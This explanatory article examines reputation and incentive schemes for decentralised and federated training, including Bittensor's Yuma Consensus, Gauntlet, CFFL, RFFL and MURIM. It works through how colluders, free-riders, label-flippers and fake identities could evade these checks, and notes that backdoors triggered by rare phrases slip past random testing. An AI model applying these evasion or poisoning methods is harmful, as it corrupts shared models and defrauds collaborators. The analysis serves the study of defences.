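Here $T_i$, the validator trust, is the sum of the validator's scores after the cut. A and B each keep their full total of 1, while C keeps only 0.2, so C gets 6.3% of the validators' pay despite holding 25% of the stake. C and Q together earn 9.4% of the combined pay for miners and validators. They would have earned 17.5% if C had been honest, so the lie costs them nearly half their income.

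Bonds adjust slowly because the latest epoch typically counts for 10% and the old value for 90%. Subnets can soften the penalty or switch to a newer way of calculating bonds.

The full penalty punishes an honest validator that notices a good new miner before others do, just as it punishes a liar. If the validator gives the newcomer a rating of 0.2 while everyone else still gives zero, the blockchain cuts that rating to zero and the validator loses about a fifth of its pay. Bittensor acknowledges that a full penalty may be undesirable for this reason, but it is still the default.

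### What colluders can do with 55% of the stake, or less

If C and its partners instead hold 55% of the stake and A and B hold 45%, with the same scores as before, a majority of the stake backs 0.9 for Q. Only 45% backs 0.9 for P, so the rule cuts the honest scores for P to 0.1.

| | C holds 25% | C holds 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Q's share of the miners' pay | 12.5% | 84.4% |
| C's share of the validators' pay | 6.3% | 85.9% |
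| C and Q's share of both combined | 9.4% | 85.2% |

A and B now lose most of their pay for scoring honestly. Payments can add to stake, so C's majority will probably grow.

Colluders can also gain with a minority of the stake if honest validators disagree. Suppose C again holds 25% of the stake, and B honestly thinks Q deserves 0.2 and P 0.8, while A still gives Q 0.1 and P 0.9. If C sided with A, Q would get 10.4% of the miners' pay. If C sides with B instead, 60% of the stake backs the higher score and Q gets 16.7%. C's own pay stays at about 26%, so the lie costs it nothing, and its scores look exactly like an honest opinion.

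In simulations with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, Bittensor also found that disagreement helps colluders. The honest side started with 60% of the stake. To keep that share, it had to do 60% of the useful work when the scores had no random spread, 67% when their standard deviation was 20% of the average score, and 73% when it was 40%. Real subnets usually fall between the last two levels. Bittensor concludes that, where opinions vary this much, a coalition with 40% of the stake that does at least 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time.

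Changing the 50% threshold would not solve this. Lowering it to 40% would let smaller coalitions push through inflated scores, and raising it to 60% would leave honest validators unprotected if they held less than 60% of the stake. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, only the network's central governance can change the threshold, so a coalition that owns a subnet can't lower it there.

Another idea is to slip in occasional tasks with known answers. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, suggests fining validators that get these wrong. The rarer the tests, the larger the fine would have to be. With one test in every hundred tasks, it would need to be roughly a hundred times what a validator gains from one lie. The paper left the details for later work, and the method can't help with tasks for which nobody knows the right answer.

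### Copying scores instead of testing miners

Paying for agreement also rewards validators that do no testing. In the example where B disagrees with A about Q, suppose C honestly agrees with A. B then gets 32.6% of the validators' pay with 35% of the stake, because the rule cuts B's score for Q. If B skipped the tests and submitted the consensus score for each miner, it would get the full 35% and save the cost of testing.

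The scores are public, so a validator can work out the consensus and copy it instead of testing miners. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large validators did this and earned more per token than any honest validator. If most validators copy, the ratings depend on the few that still test, and bad miners stay in the subnet for longer.

To discourage copying, validators submit encrypted scores, which the blockchain reveals after a delay, much as PoCQ makes parties commit to their updates before anyone sees them. A copier has to rely on old scores, which lowers its pay if the miners' performance has changed. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* states that new subnets use this method by default. The default delay is one epoch, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*.

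The 2024 working paper tested the idea on records from 30 subnets. It added a simulated validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. It varied how long the scores stayed hidden, and mainly compared the copier's return per token with the median validator's.

- In 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return below the median. Delegators would then have a reason to move their tokens to honest validators.
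- In the other 10, the copier stayed ahead even when scores stayed hidden for almost a day.
- In none of the 30 did copying stop being worthwhile. A copier that gave up could delegate its tokens to someone else, but it would lose an 18% commission. Copying therefore remains the better choice until its return falls below 82% of the median, and it never fell that far.

A delay of one epoch, the current default, pushed the copier below the median in only five of the 30 subnets. These figures are from 2024, and the tasks and validators have changed since, but they suggest many subnets would need a longer delay.

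Longer delays hurt new miners. Each new miner has a grace period to earn a score high enough to stay in the subnet. In two of the subnets, the delay needed to beat the copier was about 23 hours and the grace period was about 17 hours, so a miner could lose its place before anyone's scores for it took effect. The working paper advises subnet owners to extend the grace period by the length of the delay.

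Even a long delay doesn't help if the ranking of miners hardly changes, because old scores are then as good as new ones. Bittensor advises subnet owners to choose tasks on which miners have to keep improving. That is good advice for a contest, but some useful work, such as storing files reliably, may not change much from day to day.

The working paper also considers tasks without a clear right answer, such as judging generated images. For these it proposes peer prediction, which pays two validators according to how often they agree about the same piece of work, minus how often they agree about different pieces. Suppose half of all images are good, and two honest validators agree on 90% of the images they both judge. One validator's verdict on one image will match the other's verdict on a different image about 50% of the time, so their payment is based on the difference, 0.4. Two validators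 that mark every image as good agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they get nothing. The scheme still requires hiding the verdicts, because a validator that saw the other's verdicts first could copy them image by image.

### Who holds the stake

Yuma Consensus assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake, so it matters how many people would have to collude to get a majority. Lui and Sun studied 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control a majority of the stake.

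Most of these wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote on scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held a median of 66%. The true figure could be higher because one person can own several wallets. But some of a validator's stake may belong to delegators, who can withdraw it if they notice misconduct.

Lui and Sun also conclude that the network pays for stake rather than quality. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets, as expected, because the formula multiplies by stake. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance.

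The miners' figures are weaker evidence than they look. A miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its pay, and the two may be correlated because successful miners build up stake from their earnings. Performance is also poorly measured, using the miner's "trust" score, which Bittensor defines as the share of its stake-weighted score that remains after the cut. A miner that everyone agrees is bad has perfect trust, so a weak link between trust and pay doesn't show that good work goes unrewarded.

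To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2% to about 20%. But a rich holder could avoid the cap by spreading its tokens over many wallets. Counting stake in full prevents this trick, so the cap would bring back the problem of false identities. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a decentralised AI company.

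Their data end one day before a major change in how the network divides new TAO among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators on the whole network decided how much each subnet received. On 13 February 2025, market prices began to determine the amounts instead, as *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) explains. Each subnet now has its own token, and people stake in the subnet by buying that token from a pool. In July 2025, one subnet token counted as one unit of voting stake and one TAO as 0.18 units.

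A subnet token's price rises as people buy it, because the pool keeps the product of its two reserves constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so a token costs 0.1 TAO. If someone buys 5,000 tokens, half the tokens remain, so the TAO reserve must double to 2,000. The buyer therefore pays 1,000 TAO, twice what the tokens would have cost at the starting price. This makes it expensive to buy a majority quickly, but an attacker can now target a single small subnet. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration considerably, so their figures may not describe the current network.

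### Gauntlet: scoring an update by its effect on the model

The best-documented use of these ratings for joint training is a scheme called Gauntlet. Before Gauntlet, Bittensor's main training subnet ran a contest in which every miner trained a whole model alone. By August 2024 this had produced models with 700 million to 14 billion parameters. But *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner took the whole reward, which encouraged miners to keep their models to themselves.

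In Gauntlet, the miners train one language model together. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how validators rate each miner's update. A validator measures the model's loss $L$, its average prediction error, on a random sample of training text. It then applies a small step along the miner's update $\Delta_p$ and measures the loss again:

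$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's current parameters, and $\beta$ sets the step size. A positive score means the update improved the model. FDPDDL's leave-one-out test is similar, but it removes one party's values from the combined update. Gauntlet tests each update by itself, so two colluders can't make harmful updates look useful by having them cancel out.

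Testing every update would take too long, so in the first run the validators tested five miners per round. A miner's raw score also varies a lot between rounds, even when the miner does nothing differently. Gauntlet therefore ranks the five miners and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. A miner's rating carries over between rounds and rises when the miner beats others, much like a chess player's. In a simulation, a miner that trained on twice as much text soon had a clearly higher rating, while one whose model was three steps out of date quickly fell behind.

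### Checking that miners did their own training

Every miner can see the others' updates, so a free-rider could copy a good one and get a good loss score. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each miner its own portion of the text in every round. An update should help most on text that was used to train it. The validator checks whether the update reduces the loss more on the miner's assigned text than on random text, and keeps a running average:

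$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{score on assigned text} - \text{score on random text})$$

The sign is +1 if the update did better on the assigned text and −1 if it did worse, and $\gamma$ sets how long past results affect the average. If a miner passes 80% of the time, $\mu_p$ settles at around 0.6. A copier should pass about half the time, which brings its average close to zero. The miner's final score is $\mu_p$ times its skill rating, so a copier with an excellent rating still scores close to zero.

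Because only the sign counts, someone with two identities may be able to get around the check by training a single update on the text assigned to both and submitting it twice. It would probably pass under each name, although the validators could easily spot two identical files. Small changes would make the copies harder to find, as they did in the tests of PoCQ.

Validators also run quick checks on more of the miners. They look for late, missing or wrongly formatted updates, and compare a few of each miner's parameters with their own to see whether its model is up to date. Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter. An earlier version let the miners' models drift apart, so validators couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the update or from the difference between the models.

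To set payments, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the group from every score and squares the result. This discourages miners from splitting their computers across several registrations. Ten machines working as one miner that scores 10 points above the minimum earn 100 units, while the same machines registered as ten miners, each 1 point above it, earn 10 units in total. Squaring also makes a small operator earn much less per machine than a large one.

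### How much an attacker could still do

In the first run, only the 15 highest-scoring miners contributed to the model, each with equal weight. Gauntlet scales their updates to the same size before averaging them, so no miner can dominate the average by sending enormous values. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a miner can still do harm if the tests don't detect its attack, or before its score falls.

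A good rating gives an attacker some of that time. With 25 miners and five tests per round, a trusted miner has an 80% chance of avoiding the loss test in each round. Even when the validator tests the miner, random text is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that reacts only to a rare phrase.

The scheme also relies heavily on one validator. Several validators can score the miners, and Yuma Consensus combines their scores to set the payments, but the validator with the most stake supplies the list of the top 15 miners and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. While it remains, a dishonest top validator could choose whose updates shape the model without holding half the stake.

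### From 1.2 to 72 billion parameters

The first model trained with Gauntlet had 1.2 billion parameters and took 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval, and miners earned real cryptocurrency. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model of similar size with AdamW, a standard training method. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and school science. In the table, "tokens" means pieces of text.

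| Training | Text used | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet, open network | 100 to 200 billion tokens | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW, central | 120 billion tokens | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The results are almost the same, but the open network may have used much more text. Miners could process as much as they liked, and the payments encouraged them to do more than the minimum. The comparison therefore shows that the scheme can train a working model, but not how efficiently it does so.

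In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a later, far larger run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They describe it as the largest joint training run over the internet up to that time. The table compares the model with two trained in data centres, LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, and with INTELLECT-1, which came from an earlier internet run that admitted only approved participants. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions.

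| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches the two data-centre models, though both were well behind the best models by 2026. The training data and methods differed, so we can't tell from the table what effect training in an open network had.

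Communication was not a serious obstacle. Miners trained for 20 minutes at a time, then compressed their updates more than 146-fold and spent about 70 seconds exchanging them. INTELLECT-1 had needed over eight minutes for each exchange, even though its model was much smaller.

At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 miners sent updates each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The spare miners could replace anyone who dropped out. No one needed permission to join, but each miner was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. That requirement excludes most people and makes false identities costly, provided that each identity has to do its own training.

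The run is good evidence that Gauntlet can keep a large group of paid strangers working on one model for a long time, but weaker evidence that it can resist attacks. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filtered out poor work and suspected copying, but they don't report how many miners tried to cheat or how many succeeded. Most participants presumably joined to earn tokens, so they had little reason to ruin the model they were paid to train. Neither report tests the scheme against deliberate poisoning by miners with good ratings, the kind of attack that defeated FLARE and PoCQ.

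A month after the report came out, Covenant AI, the team behind both runs, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised system. It alleged that he had suspended payments to its subnets, restricted its moderation rights and put pressure on it by selling tokens. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves, a co-author of the 2025 Gauntlet paper, denied forcing the company out and said that a co-founder has no power to suspend payments. TAO lost 15% of its value after the announcement, which reduced what every miner and validator earned, regardless of their ratings.

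## When a central server keeps the ratings: CFFL and RFFL

A central server that runs the training receives every update, so it may not need the parties' opinions of one another. Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, wrote that FPPDL's private ratings between pairs of parties "may not be directly applicable" in this setting. Lyu, who had led the work on FPPDL, helped design two replacements in which the server does all the rating. CFFL (collaborative fair federated learning) tests each update on data that the server holds. RFFL (robust and fair federated learning) needs no test data because it compares each update with the weighted average of all updates.

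Both keep FPPDL's aim of giving better models to bigger contributors, so the parties still end up with different models.

### CFFL: testing updates on the server's data

Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, set aside 10% of the training examples as a validation set for the server. In each round, a party uploads either its whole update or only the largest tenth of the values. The server adds these values to a model and measures its accuracy on the validation set. It then divides the result by the sum of all the parties' accuracies to get a share $x_j$, and calculates a score:

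$$c_j = \sinh(5x_j)$$

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, curves upwards and so widens the gap between good and bad parties. Suppose three parties have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 10%, so their shares are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. Applying sinh and rescaling changes the shares to 0.56, 0.42 and 0.03.

The server averages each score with the party's old reputation and rescales the results to add up to one. It removes any party whose reputation is below a third of the average, or a sixth if the parties have different numbers of classes. In the example, the weakest party's reputation would drop from 0.33 to 0.05, and the server would remove it after one round.

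The sinh step has little effect in larger groups, because each party's share is smaller and sinh is almost a straight line near zero. With 20 parties, the largest group tested, a party with half the average accuracy would get 49.6% of the average score, compared with 50% without sinh.

Reputation determines how many values of the combined update a party may download. The server also multiplies this number by the party's data size relative to the largest party's, so a party could download more values by exaggerating its data size.

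With 20 parties, the best digit model reached 93.3% accuracy under CFFL, compared with 90.6% when the same party trained alone and 96.3% under ordinary federated averaging. The fairness correlation was at least 0.96 on digits and between 0.80 and 0.99 on the Adult income data.

Lyu and colleagues also report that CFFL always caught a free-rider who sent random values. A free-rider who sends values close to zero could be harder to catch, because the server measures the model's accuracy after the update, not how much the update improved it. When parties upload only a tenth of their values, the server adds them to the shared model. Values close to zero would leave that model almost unchanged, and the free-rider would get credit for its accuracy.

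The validation set is another difficulty. A group of hospitals may have no representative patient records to give the server, and if the set contains no rare cases, a hospital that specialises in them looks useless.

### RFFL: comparing directions

Like Gauntlet, RFFL scales every update to the same length, here called $\gamma$. If $\Delta w_i$ is party $i$'s update and $r_i$ its reputation, the combined update is

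$$g = \sum_i r_i\,\gamma\,\frac{\Delta w_i}{\lVert \Delta w_i\rVert}$$

The server then compares the direction of each party's update with that of $g$, using cosine similarity, and changes the party's reputation:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = 0.95\,r_i + 0.05\cos(g, \Delta w_i)$$

The reputations of the remaining parties add up to one. With $N$ parties, the server permanently removes any party whose reputation falls below $1/(3N)$. For a model with $D$ parameters, each remaining party has a download quota of

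$$\text{quota}_i = D\,\frac{r_i^{\text{new}}}{\max_j r_j^{\text{new}}}$$

It receives that many of the largest values in $g$, minus its own contribution, and adds them to its own update. The parties never see the reputations.

The table shows one round for three parties with equal reputations, $\gamma = 1$ and two parameters. C sends the exact opposite of A's update.

| Party | Update | Old reputation | Cosine | New reputation | Quota |
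|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.357 | 97% |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.367 | 100% |
| C | (−1, 0) | 0.333 | −0.8 | 0.277 | 75% |

The updates from A and C cancel out, so the combined update is (0.27, 0.20), which points in the same direction as B's. In a model with 100,000 parameters, C could still download the 75,000 largest values. If all three kept sending the same updates, C's reputation would fall below the threshold of 0.111 after the fourth round.

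Past rounds count for less in larger groups than the weight of 0.95 suggests, because rescaling shrinks old reputations as the group grows but does not shrink the cosines. If ten honest parties score 0.9 in every round and two free-riders score zero, the free-riders fall below the threshold after three rounds. This fits the experiments, in which the server removed free-riders within five rounds. The server would remove an honest party just as quickly if its unusual data earned it a score of zero.

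### Accuracy and fairness

Xu and Lyu report that RFFL's models were more accurate than those from ordinary federated averaging. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent for groups of ten.

| Data | Alone | Federated averaging | CFFL | RFFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, equal shares | 91 | 93 | 90 | 96 |
| Digits, unequal amounts | 88 | 92 | 85 | 95 |
| Digits, unequal numbers of classes | 53 | 53 | 34 | 73 |
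| Colour photographs, equal shares | 46 | 48 | 39 | 61 |
| Colour photographs, unequal numbers of classes | 31 | 32 | 22 | 35 |

The fairness correlation was at least 0.98 for these groups when their data were unequal.

The paper's other results cast doubt on the comparison. With equal shares of the digits, federated averaging reached 97% when two free-riders sent random values, four points more than without them. RFFL's honest parties reached only 91 to 94% in that test. The figures for some rival defences look wrong too. The median often scored 1% or less on ten digits, where guessing gives 10%. In the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, it reached about 98% with no attackers and the same mix of digits for all parties. RFFL may work well, but these experiments are weak evidence that it works better than other methods.

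### Ten honest parties and eleven attackers

RFFL did clearly better than federated averaging against some crude attacks. When two of 12 parties multiplied their updates by −100, honest parties had 92 to 94% accuracy under RFFL and 10% under federated averaging. The results were similar when the attackers replaced values with their reciprocals.

Label-flippers are harder to spot. They train on images of the digit 1 labelled as 7, but label the other nine digits correctly, so most of what they send is useful. RFFL did not identify all of them even when there were only two.

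Xu and Lyu then tested ten honest parties against 11 label-flippers. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Method | Best accuracy | 1s read as 7s | 1s read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 90.9 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.3 | 0 | 98.8 |
| RFFL | 93.5 | 0 | 99.1 |

A closer study in the RFFL paper's appendix casts doubt on the method's apparent resistance to an attacking majority. It tracked the reputations of five honest parties facing two, five or ten label-flippers, with equal and unequal amounts of data. The honest parties' reputations quickly fell below the threshold, and almost all the runs ended with only attackers in the group. A third of the runs had only two attackers, so a minority may have been enough to force out the honest parties in at least one of them.

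Once removed, the honest parties trained alone, so the attackers could no longer affect their models. This probably happened in the larger test too. Honest parties could reach 91% accuracy by training alone and got about 93% with RFFL in most of the attack tests, so their accuracy isn't enough to show whether they were still working together. The fairness score wouldn't show this either, because a group in which everyone trains alone gets a perfect score.

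Xu and Lyu acknowledge that RFFL can handle only a limited number of attackers. A competitor that wants to break up the collaboration would count exceeding that limit as a success, particularly because RFFL never lets removed parties back in.

### Judging updates by an average they helped to make

RFFL's reference is circular. The parties' updates determine the combined update, which determines their reputations, which determine how much their next updates count. Once a group of attackers has pulled the combined update towards its own, its members' reputations rise and their updates gain still more weight.

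A made-up case shows how few attackers this takes. Suppose $h$ honest parties send updates that have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, and $k$ attackers all send the same update, at right angles to the honest ones. Each honest update agrees fully with itself and partly with the $h - 1$ other honest updates, while an attacker's agrees fully with all $k$ hostile ones. If everyone starts with the same reputation, the attackers score higher whenever

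$$k > 1 + (h-1)\rho$$

With ten honest parties and $\rho = 0.5$, this takes six attackers. With $\rho = 0.2$, which might happen when the parties' data differ a lot, it takes only three. Four attackers would push all ten honest parties below RFFL's threshold after about 26 rounds if the updates kept the same directions. Xu and Lyu trained their digit models for 60 rounds. A server could easily notice identical updates, but the attackers could vary theirs slightly.

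Agreement with the average may also be a poor measure of contribution when nobody attacks. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared this agreement with an approximate Shapley value in groups of nine. The rank correlation was between 0.00 and 0.21, far below that of their own Everybody-Else score. However, their formula for agreement compares whole models, which all contain the same starting model, so the result may understate how well RFFL's comparison of updates works.

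One way to weaken the feedback is to choose a reference that doesn't depend on reputation. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) describes a server that uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Attackers can't move this point arbitrarily far as long as they are in the minority. An update close to it gets a mark of 1, one far away gets 0, and the rest get a mark in between. The server weights each update by the party's reputation multiplied by its mark for that round, so an update marked 0 gets no weight, however good the party's record. The reference still depends on the parties' updates, so an honest party whose update is far from the others remains at a disadvantage.

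Bouchiha and Blanc keep the loop because it reduces the influence of parties that their filter repeatedly rejects. They start reputation's influence at zero and raise it gradually during a warm-up period, which stops early mistakes from counting too much.

### MURIM: checking what parties claim

*MURIM*, the incentive scheme from December 2025, still measures contribution by comparing a party's update with the global one, but it also checks what parties tell the server. The server treats a party as suspect if it claims to have a fast computer but takes a long time to train. It also looks for unusual contributions, which may mean a party has added more privacy noise than the rules allow. The server records its assessments as subjective-logic opinions, like those in Kang's scheme, and rewards parties for contribution, speed and reliability.

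In MURIM's experiments, the "liars" are parties that break these rules. With 100 parties and ten liars, the server removed all ten and no honest parties when the data were IID. With non-IID data, it either kept some liars or removed some honest parties, depending on the threshold. At a low threshold on the digits, it kept an average of 1.6 liars and removed no honest parties. At twice that threshold, it removed all the liars and 3.8 honest parties. On the Adult data, it removed ten of the 90 honest parties at the strictest threshold. The paper leaves guarantees against collusion for future work.

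MURIM's averaging rule gives more weight to updates whose direction few parties share. Suppose nine parties send updates in the same direction and a tenth sends one at right angles to them. With the rule's smoothing constant close to zero, each of the nine gets a weight of 1/18 and the tenth gets 1/2. This would help a specialist hospital, and it would prevent nine identical fakes from having more influence together than a single party. But it would also give a lone attacker half the weight if the earlier checks missed it.

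### What a server changes

A server can compare all the updates directly, so the parties don't have to test one another. In a group of fifty, this takes 50 uploads and 50 downloads per round, compared with FPPDL's 2,450 transfers. Colluders can't agree on false labels or report an honest party for expulsion, because the server doesn't collect the parties' opinions. They can influence it only through their updates.

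Everyone has to trust the server. Its operator could give a friend a high reputation or quietly cut a competitor's quota, and in RFFL nobody could check because the reputations are secret. The cryptographic proofs in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* would let the parties check the server's averaging, but they limit the choice of rule for combining updates. The paper gives more weight to updates close to a common reference, partly because other rules, such as the median, take a lot of computation to prove.

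Unlike FPPDL's ratings, a single score also can't reflect differences between pairs of parties. In RFFL, two children's hospitals can't choose to learn more from each other than from a clinic for the elderly.

The server could partly correct this without asking anyone for a rating. With fifty parties, it could compare all 1,225 pairs of updates and give each party a different average. But it could not run FDPDDL's leave-one-out test on a party's private records. Mutual rating can therefore still be useful with a server when the parties want different things from the model and only they have the data to judge.

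*Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) combines mutual rating with federated training of models that predict the time until an event such as death. The system groups parties with similar data. Within each group, parties exchange updates and feedback on one another's reputations, and the average of their updates, weighted by reputation, becomes the group's model. A children's hospital could then learn mainly from similar hospitals, although it would still share one model with its whole group.

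### Rating updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation removes the server's main advantage because it shows the server only the sum of the parties' updates, while CFFL's test and RFFL's comparison both need each party's own update. Researchers have still found several ways to rate parties.

If different parties take part in each round, the server can learn about the quality of each party's data from the sums. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020) describes a method that evaluates the combined update in every round and scores everyone who contributed to it. A party with poor data should appear in more bad rounds than chance would predict. The method ranked parties by data quality better than a baseline in tests with up to 100 parties, ten of which trained in each round. It can't rank five hospitals that all train in every round, because each round's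 score applies to all of them.

In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) instead have the server check the summed updates of overlapping groups. As a made-up example, suppose nine parties are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the server receives the sum of the updates in each row and column. If only the first row and the second column produce bad models, the attacker is probably the party where they cross. If there are two attackers in different rows and columns, there are four suspects. The server can't work out the nine updates from the six sums, but each party's update is now combined with only two others instead of eight. Smaller groups make attackers easier to identify but give the parties less privacy.

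The Everybody-Else score, in which the parties rate one another indirectly, also works here, but some parties have more influence on it than others. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested it with six parties, one party supplied 27 to 31% of the total behind each of the other five parties' scores, where an equal split would be 20%. Such a party could do a lot of damage by under-reporting. Replacing the sum of the reports with their median might help. The score also becomes less accurate as the group grows. Its rank correlation with the approximate Shapley value was at least 0.94 with six parties and at most 0.87 with 15.

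More recent methods let servers calculate a rating without seeing the update behind it. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds each update with a random mask added, along with an encrypted copy of the mask. A second server holds the decryption key. Together they calculate the cosine between the hidden update and a reference, which is the number needed for a rating like RFFL's. The two servers must not collude, because the second could decrypt the mask for the first to subtract. *PRoVeFL* (2026) applies Krum and FLTrust to encrypted updates. FLTrust compares each update with one from the server. These methods make it possible for a server to keep reputations under secure aggregation, but they require extra computation and further trust assumptions.

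In FLARE, each party adds random noise to its update before sending it, and the server calculates reputations from the noisy version. The noise can easily hide what the reputations are meant to measure. Suppose a model has 100,000 parameters and the noise in each one has a standard deviation of 1% of the update's total length. The total noise is then about three times as long as the update. If a party sent the same update twice, the cosine between the noisy versions would be about 0.09. Younesi and colleagues compare each update with a running average of earlier ones, which reduces the noise in the average but not in the latest update.

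### Reputation without names

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, from 2021, takes another approach. The server sees each update in full but doesn't know who made it. "Co-utility" means that following the rules is in each participant's own interest. An update travels as follows:

1. A party encrypts its update so that only the server can open it, signs the message and passes it to another party.
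2. The second party either delivers it or passes it on to someone else, choosing at random. If it does each half the time, an update goes through an average of two helpers.
3. The server decrypts the update and judges it.
4. If the update is good, the author and the first helper can each claim half of a fixed reward in reputation.
5. If it is bad, the server reports the party that delivered it. That party can avoid the penalty by producing the signed message it received from the previous party, and so on back to the author.

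Each participant usually has at least three randomly assigned accountability managers. These managers trace the author and change the reputations, so the server never finds out whom they have punished.

A high reputation makes it easier to find helpers. The server also discards some updates delivered by low-reputation parties without reading them. In the simulation, it discarded half of the updates delivered by parties with a reputation of zero and none from parties with a reputation of 0.5 or more.

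The simulation had 100 parties, ten of which sent bad updates 80% of the time. After 500 rounds, the correlation between reputation and behaviour was 0.998. But when a good party turned bad at round 100, its reputation didn't fall to the level of the other bad parties until about round 260. The server discarded 2,831 of the 50,000 updates without checking them, and even late in the run about a fifth of the updates it discarded were good. About 4,000 updates were bad, so at least 40% of the bad ones must still have reached the server's own check.

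That check labels an update as bad if it lies unusually far from the centre of the batch, so updates are again judged against a reference they helped to set, and honest participants with unusual data can again be marked as bad. The paper acknowledges that such checks work poorly on non-IID data. Privacy depends on the server not colluding with the first helpers, who know where updates come from.

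An update's content may also reveal which party sent it. FLARE's consistency score relies on a party's updates resembling its earlier ones. If they do, a curious server could use that resemblance to link a party's anonymous updates, especially those of a hospital with unusual patients.

### Phones that seldom return

All these reputations depend on repeated contact with the same parties. Suppose a server trains a model on a million phones and picks 100 at random for each round. After 1,000 rounds, about 90% of the phones have never taken part, and only about 5% of the rest have taken part more than once. Nearly every phone the server picks still has its starting reputation, so weighting the phones by reputation makes little difference. Whitewashing is unnecessary because a phone with a bad record is unlikely to be picked again soon.

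The experiments don't test anything close to this situation. In FLARE's tests, each party took part about 20 times. FLARE's reliability score could also penalise phones just because the server hadn't picked them. With a million phones, the server has to rely mainly on checks within each round, such as taking the median or comparing each update with one it has trained itself.

Having phones rate one another would be even less practical. A million phones would need nearly a trillion ratings to cover every pair, and almost none of those pairs would ever train in the same round.
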